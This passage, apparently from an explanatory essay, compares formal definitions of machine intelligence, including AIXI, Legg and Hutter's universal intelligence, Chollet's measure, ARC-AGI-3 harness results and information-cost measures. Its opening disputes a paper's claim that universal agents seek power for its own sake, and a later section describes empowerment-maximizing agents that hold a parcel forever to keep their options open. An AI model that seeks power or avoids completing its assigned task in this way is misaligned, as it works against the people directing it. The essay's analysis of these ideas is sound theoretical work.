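where π* is the best policy and ζ is the policy that Self-AIXI predicts for itself. With experience ζ approaches π*, the divergence shrinks to zero and E_var rises to E. They conclude that universal agents maximize empowerment, and that such agents would seek power for its own sake as well as for the rewards it brings.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a shrinking divergence shows that the estimate has approached E, not that the agent has moved to a place where E is large. Suppose AIXI can choose between two sorting lines, one with a fixed chute above bin 8 and the other with a selector that reaches bins 1 to 7. AIXI takes the chute because it earns 7 per parcel and the selector earns at most 6, even though the selector has 2.81 bits of empowerment and the chute has none.

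The derivation also has a problem, because Hayashi and Takahashi replace the probability of the actions given their outcome with the probability that the policy gave those actions beforehand. For a single action, the two can be equal only if the outcome carries no information about the action, in which case the mutual information is zero. They present no experiments. Their example of an agent that prefers the region with more control, when both regions give the same reward, already assumes that the agent seeks empowerment.

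### When open options are a poor guide

Empowerment is most useful when nobody yet knows what the agent will have to do. Suppose tomorrow a customer will name one of the eight bins, each equally likely, and the operator has to hit it. He succeeds for certain with the selector for any bin, half the time with the selector for pairs, and one time in eight with the chute or the broken lever. In each case his chance of success is 2ᴱ/8. The customer's eight possible requests have 3 bits of entropy, so a device with 2 bits of empowerment can't satisfy them all reliably. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) makes the same comparison for a person working alongside a robot, between the person's empowerment over a period of time and log₂ N, the entropy of N equally likely goals.

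Once the customer has asked for bin 8, ranking the devices by empowerment gives the wrong order. A chute above bin 8 now does as well as the best selector and twice as well as the selector for pairs, but its empowerment is still zero, the same as the broken lever's. Empowerment also depends on the number of options and not on their value, so a selector for the seven worst bins has more of it than a selector for the two best.

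An agent that maximizes empowerment may never settle on one outcome. The trolley with two moves of foresight would leave bin 8 for the middle of the row, even if it had been sent to bin 8 and had nothing left to do. The problem is worse when finishing a task requires a step that the agent can't undo. While the trolley holds a parcel that it could still take to any bin, it has 3 bits of options. Dropping the parcel would remove those options, so the trolley would hold it forever. An occupancy maximizer likewise puts off any step that leaves it with only one thing to do, such as walking into the cat or finishing its job.

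Adding a goal helps only if the bonus for keeping options open is small enough. Suppose delivery to bin 8 is worth 7 and each bit of options is worth w for every step the trolley keeps it. With γ at 0.9, holding the parcel forever is worth 30w, so the trolley delivers it only if w is below about 0.23. With γ at 0.99, the trolley gives future bonuses more weight, so it delivers the parcel only if w is below about 0.023.

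In decision theory, the value of waiting depends on what the agent expects to learn. If the customer will name the bin tomorrow, and a correct delivery is worth 7 and a wrong one nothing, dropping the parcel now earns 7/8 on average and waiting earns 7. Waiting is therefore worth 6.125 more, minus any loss from the delay. If the customer has already named the bin, or never will, waiting gains nothing, although the trolley has 3 bits of options in every case.

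## Comparing agents across tasks and costs

A chute above bin 8 gets a perfect score as long as every customer wants bin 8, but fails when one wants another bin. So to judge an agent's intelligence, a tester has to combine its results on many tasks and decide how much each task counts. Two agents with the same results may also have used very different amounts of training, energy or computing time, and the tester has to decide whether that matters.

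### Reward in every computable environment

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for what experts' definitions of human intelligence have in common. They settled on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then defined each part of that phrase mathematically.

An environment μ takes the agent's actions one at a time and returns an observation and a reward. V(π,μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect there. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so none can swamp the others by paying more. They include every such environment that a computer program can describe, even if it contains random events. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all count equally. Each gets a weight of 2^−K(μ), where K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity in bits:

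Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) V(π,μ)

Each extra bit needed to describe an environment halves its weight, so 20 extra bits reduce it to about a millionth.

The weights favor agents that use Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter give the example of an intelligence test that asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

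In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a stranger lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each. He hands over the note if the player says "yes" and keeps it if the player says "no". By the thirteenth note, a sensible player has learned to say "yes", but this time the stranger shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might survive. Legg and Hutter want to credit the sensible player, and averaging over environments does this, because a game with a trap in round 13 takes longer to describe than the same game without one and so counts for less in the average.

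Legg and Hutter rank some simple agents by reasoning about the formula. A learner that records which action has brought the best reward after each observation beats an agent that acts at random. It also beats the chess computer Deep Blue, because chess has little weight in the formula and Deep Blue can't do anything else. A learner that remembers the last two steps does better still because it can handle an environment that gives reward only when the agent changes its action. If it also plans two steps ahead, it will climb a playground slide for the reward of sliding down, even though climbing earns no reward and resting at the bottom earns a little. Legg and Hutter say such comparisons are usually hard to establish for more complex agents, and they don't know how well a human would do.

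AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, has the highest possible score because it maximizes Υ, the expected reward when the probability of facing each environment μ is 2^−K(μ).

Nobody can compute Υ, because it depends on K. Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, not a test. They compare it to the definition of a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, which is useful even though a tester can check for only some regularities. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness looked for a practical version and noted that it is not straightforward to build.

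### Three customers and two agents

A small example shows how much the comparison of agents depends on the weights. A customer receives eight parcels and wants each one in a particular bin, which she reveals only after the parcel has landed. Each correct delivery scores 1/8. One customer always wants bin 8. Another wants bins 1 to 8 in order. A third starts with bin 1 and moves three bins to the right each time, counting bin 1 as the next bin after bin 8, so she wants 1, 4, 7, 2, 5, 8, 3, 6.

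The chute sends everything to bin 8. The other agent is a learner with a selector that can reach any bin. It sends the first parcel to bin 1 and the second to the bin the customer wanted for the first. After that, it assumes she will move by the same number of bins as last time. It makes one mistake with each customer.

The last two columns give the length of the shortest program for each customer in two invented programming languages. Language A has a short instruction for addition, and language B doesn't.

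| Customer wants | Chute's reward | Learner's reward | Bits in A | Bits in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin 8 every time | 1 | 7/8 | 1 | 1 |
| The next bin each time | 1/8 | 7/8 | 3 | 5 |
| Three bins further each time | 1/8 | 7/8 | 4 | 6 |

In language A, the weights are 1/2, 1/8 and 1/16, so the scores are

chute: 1/2 × 1 + 1/8 × 1/8 + 1/16 × 1/8 ≈ 0.52

learner: (1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16) × 7/8 ≈ 0.60

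In language B, the weights are 1/2, 1/32 and 1/64. The chute scores 0.51 and the learner 0.48, so the chute is now the more intelligent agent, although both agents behave exactly as before. (Real programs would be much longer, but adding the same number of bits to all of them would multiply both scores by the same factor.)

Only the weights in Υ come from information theory. A weight of 2^−K is the probability that corresponds to a code length of K bits. The rewards are ordinary utilities, and they define the goal, because each environment determines what it rewards. Υ is therefore an expected utility with an information-theoretic prior, and reducing uncertainty raises it only if this leads to reward. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that always gives the maximum reward, where an agent that does nothing does as well as one that can predict everything.

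The formula also doesn't favor any particular goal. An environment that rewards filling bin 8 and one that rewards filling the shredder have programs of about the same length, so they get about the same weight. A high score means an agent is good at finding out what is rewarded and doing it. A warehouse operator who wants to know whether an agent will fill bin 8 has to choose their own environments and weights.

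### Leike and Hutter's rigged machines

Changing the programming language, or reference machine, can add a fixed number of bits to K. This hardly matters for forecasts of a long record, but it can greatly change the ratio between two environments' weights in Υ. Ten bits can change a weight by a factor of 1,024, and two bits were enough to reverse the ranking in the example above.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that a suitable choice of machine can produce almost any ranking of agents. Suppose AIXI's first move is to set a lever to position 1, and an environment never gives any reward after that move but always gives the maximum reward after any other first move. If the machine assigns this environment 99% of the total weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99.

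They also show that for any computable policy, including doing nothing, some machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They do this with what they call a dogmatic prior. Suppose AIXI starts out about 99% sure that it will never get reward again if it departs from the policy "always choose bin 5". While it obeys, it sees what it would see if the belief were false, so it never gets evidence against the belief. AIXI therefore expects to earn less than 0.01 by disobeying, and it obeys as long as it expects the policy to earn more. The same construction can make AIXI get only a third of its answers right when predicting a sequence of binary digits, which is worse than tossing a coin.

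A defender can answer that these machines are obviously rigged, and Leike and Hutter agree that they should count as unnatural. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller tried to answer this by having universal machines simulate one another at random, with shorter translation programs more likely, and looking for each machine's long-run share. Leike and Hutter report that no stable set of shares exists.

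Another suggestion is to accept only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, using short programs. This doesn't rule out much. With the 1% threshold above, the dogmatic machine can imitate the standard one with a program of at most 7 bits. The standard machine needs a longer program to imitate the dogmatic one, but most of the extra length describes the policy, and a policy like "do nothing" has a short description. Someone also has to choose the standard machine.

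Leike and Hutter mention a symmetric prior, due to Legg and Veness, under which an agent that acts at random scores 1/2. If every environment has the same weight as a copy with the rewards reversed, an agent that ignores its rewards can't score above 1/2, because it loses in one what it gains in the other. This keeps an agent that does nothing from ranking first, but it doesn't determine how much weight each pair of environments should get.

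Extra exploration can help the agent escape a bad prior. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent that explores enough for its average performance to approach the best possible, whichever machine is used. They doubt that this is a good standard, because BayesExp has to take actions it expects to be very damaging or dangerous, and an agent can also meet the standard by entering a trap where its actions barely matter. Even with a better agent, testers would still have to choose which machine to use for scoring.

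*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. A tester who still uses these weights can publish the reference machine before seeing any results. Others can then reproduce the ranking, though they may disagree with the choice of machine.

### Chollet's definition

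The learner on the sorting line worked out each customer's rule after two parcels. Three machines with the three sequences already stored in them could get the same results. Υ doesn't distinguish between an agent that learns quickly and one whose designer supplied the answers.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC benchmark, made this distinction central in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks, taking account of prior knowledge, experience and how hard it is to generalize. In simplified form, the contribution of one task is

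skill reached × difficulty of generalizing / (prior knowledge + experience)

Chollet measures the last three quantities with Kolmogorov complexity. Prior knowledge is the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts learning. Experience is the share it gets from the data. The difficulty of generalizing is the share that neither the system's initial state nor the best solution to the training examples provides.

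Suppose two learners reach the same skill, and generalizing is equally hard for both. Each starts with a tenth of the information the solution requires. The first gets another three tenths from experience, and the second gets seven tenths. Each learner's score is divided by its total, 0.4 for the first and 0.8 for the second, so the first scores twice as high. With skill and difficulty equal, data that reduces a learner's uncertainty about the solution therefore lowers its score. Equating intelligence with the number of bits of uncertainty removed would instead rank the second learner higher.

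The choice of tasks, the skill each requires and the value placed on each define the goal. Like Υ, the complete formula cannot be computed. ARC is a practical test based on the same idea.

### What ARC-AGI measures

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shows a few examples of a change to a colored grid, and the solver must apply the same change to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and that each task in ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two members of the public. The new puzzles limit how much a solver can gain by memorizing answers, but the number of correct answers doesn't show how much training the solver needed.

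ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, comes closer to measuring efficiency. It is a set of games in which the agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored squares and a list of legal moves, but no rules or stated goal. Its score compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with the number taken by people playing for the first time. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. The paper reports that the best verified score for a frontier model was 0.51% in March, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% in July.

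In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported verified scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for a newer OpenAI model. Each score came from a different harness, the software that passes observations to a model and determines what it can carry forward. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness keeps notes the model chooses to save, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations.

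| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

These scores are strong evidence of quick learning within a game. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules. ARC Prize also keeps a set of games hidden, so a model can't have memorized them.

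However, the benchmark implements only part of Chollet's definition. It controls for prior knowledge by using games built from basic concepts that people already have, but it doesn't measure how much knowledge a model brings from its training. A model that had practiced on millions of similar games would get the same score as one that had never seen a game, if both used the same number of actions. How much a model thinks between actions doesn't affect the score either, although computing costs appear beside it.

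The scores measure a model and its harness together. At maximum effort, changing the harness raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6% and cut the cost by a third. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. Zeng and colleagues say that their own harness reached about 99% on the public games with two Anthropic models, without changing the models' weights, but ARC Prize hasn't verified this. If human engineers have put useful knowledge into the harness, Chollet's formula would count it as prior knowledge.

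ARC-AGI-3's designers set the goal by deciding what completes a level, and the agent has to discover it.

### Expected utility minus the cost of information

Some theories charge an agent for the information it processes. In *Thermodynamics as a Theory of Decision-Making with Information-Processing Costs* (2013), Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun start with a default distribution P₀, which describes what the agent would do without deliberating. Moving to another distribution P has a price, proportional to the KL divergence between them. With c as the price of one bit, the agent maximizes

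E[U] − c × D(P‖P₀)

The best choice gives each outcome a probability proportional to P₀(x) × 2^(u(x)/c). The best choice for Kuhn's limited deliberator, which could move only a fixed number of bits from its default, has the same form.

Suppose the operator has a selector that can choose any of the eight bins, and he would set it at random if he didn't think. The bins have their usual utilities, from 0 for the shredder to 7 for bin 8.

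| Choice | Expected utility | Bits used | Net value at 1 per bit | Net value at 0.1 per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the selector at random | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Favor better bins, in proportion to 2^u | 6.03 | 1.04 | 4.99 | 5.93 |
| Always bin 8 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6.7 |
| Always bin 1 | 0 | 3 | −3 | −0.3 |

If each bit subtracts one unit of utility from the operator's score, the operator does best by favoring the better bins without always choosing the best one. If each bit subtracts a tenth of a unit, always choosing bin 8 is almost exactly optimal. Only the utility reflects the goal, and using bits only lowers the score. An operator who shreds everything uses as many bits as one who always fills bin 8, but scores lower than an operator who doesn't think at all.

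The cost depends on the operator's default. If the operator already chose bin 8 90% of the time out of habit, always choosing it would cost only 0.15 bits and have a net value of 6.85 at a price of 1 per bit. This makes sense if habits save effort. But a tester comparing two operators has to establish what each would have done by default and what a bit costs each of them, and cannot learn either from where the parcels land.

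Dividing the utility gained by the bits used, much as Yudkowsky suggested dividing optimization power by resources, avoids having to set an exchange rate between utility and bits. But it can favor agents that do very little. Always filling bin 8 gains 3.5 units of utility over a random setting and uses 3 bits, or 1.17 units per bit. An operator who favors the better bins very slightly, in proportion to 2^(0.1u), gains 0.36 units for about 0.018 bits, or 20 units per bit. He scores far higher on this measure, but he still sends 9.7% of parcels to the shredder, compared with 12.5% for a random setting.

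### Causal work per unit of information

*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) defines intelligence as the goal-directed work an agent produces per nat (about 1.44 bits) of information it processes irreversibly. The definition builds on Landauer's principle that erasing a bit at room temperature releases at least about 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. Fagan extends the principle to other conserved quantities, such as angular momentum.

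To find the work an agent has caused, "Measuring Intelligence as the Reduction of Uncertainty About the Future" compares what happened with what would have happened if the agent had been passive. Suppose an operator uses 1 joule to release a brake, and a 10-kilogram parcel slides down a ramp 5 meters high. The parcel loses about 490 joules of potential energy that it would otherwise have kept, so the operator has caused about 491 joules of work. If the parcel would have slid down anyway, the operator has caused only 1 joule, because the comparison excludes work that would have happened without the operator.

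The 491 joules are the same whether the ramp leads to bin 8 or the shredder. Fagan therefore adds a mathematical filter, the operator π_G, that keeps only the part of the work relevant to a goal G. Without this filter, someone who burned down the warehouse could be credited with more work than someone who delivered every parcel. Physics doesn't determine what the filter should keep.

Even with a specified goal, a figure in joules can reflect the size of the job more than the agent's ability. Suppose the operator has to read and then erase 3 bits, or 2.08 nats, to choose the right bin. If all the work counts toward the goal, he produces 236 joules per nat. If the parcels weigh twice as much, he produces 472 joules per nat, although he makes the same decisions. A tester who compares agents on different jobs would need a filter that corrects for the size of the job.

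### Useful structure

Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, objects that measures of physical efficiency don't say which of a system's internal distinctions matter. Crystals and hurricanes maintain order without being intelligent. He therefore counts only the information that a system's internal state M carries about Z, the features of the future that matter for its survival or its goal, beyond what its recent history H already provides:

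C = I(M;Z|H)

Acquisition efficiency is the increase in C divided by the energy dissipated while learning. A trained system that has stopped learning scores zero, so Djordjevic also reports adaptive reach, the average probability of success across a chosen range of environments.

Djordjevic's example has two random bits. One determines which of two actions will succeed, and the other is irrelevant. Three agents each train for eight rounds. One stores only the relevant bit, another stores only the irrelevant bit, and the third stores both. He assumes that an agent with one bit of memory erases two bits per round, that the agent storing both erases three, and that every erasure uses the least energy physics allows.

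| What the agent stores | Useful bits | Erasures | Useful bits per erasure | Training accuracy | Adaptive reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The relevant bit | 1 | 16 | 0.0625 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Both bits | 1 | 24 | 0.0417 | 100% | 0.54 |
| The irrelevant bit | 0 | 16 | 0 | 50% | 0.00 |

The agent that stores both bits holds the most information but no more useful information than the one that stores only the relevant bit. Both have perfect training accuracy, but they differ in adaptive reach because Djordjevic estimated it over 1,000 environments with one to four irrelevant bits and counted an agent as successful only if it passed a threshold of 0.8. The difference in efficiency follows directly from the assumed number of erasures. Real hardware may dissipate far more than the minimum energy, and Djordjevic proposes measuring its energy use in experiments that test whether useful structure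 predicts adaptation better than a system's size does.

The choice of Z and the standard of success specify the goal. Djordjevic acknowledges that these are parameters of the framework and don't come from physics alone. But choosing the right Z isn't enough to make an agent pursue the goal. Suppose a fourth agent stores the relevant bit and always takes the wrong action. It has 1 useful bit and an efficiency of 0.0625, the same as the best agent in the table, but it never succeeds. Of these measures, only its adaptive reach, which is zero, reflects that failure.

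Adaptive reach depends on which environments the tester includes and how often each occurs. If success is the share of parcels delivered correctly, and the three customers from the earlier example are equally common, the learner's reach is 0.88 and the chute's is 0.42. If 95% of customers always want bin 8, the learner's reach is still 0.88, but the chute's rises to 0.96.
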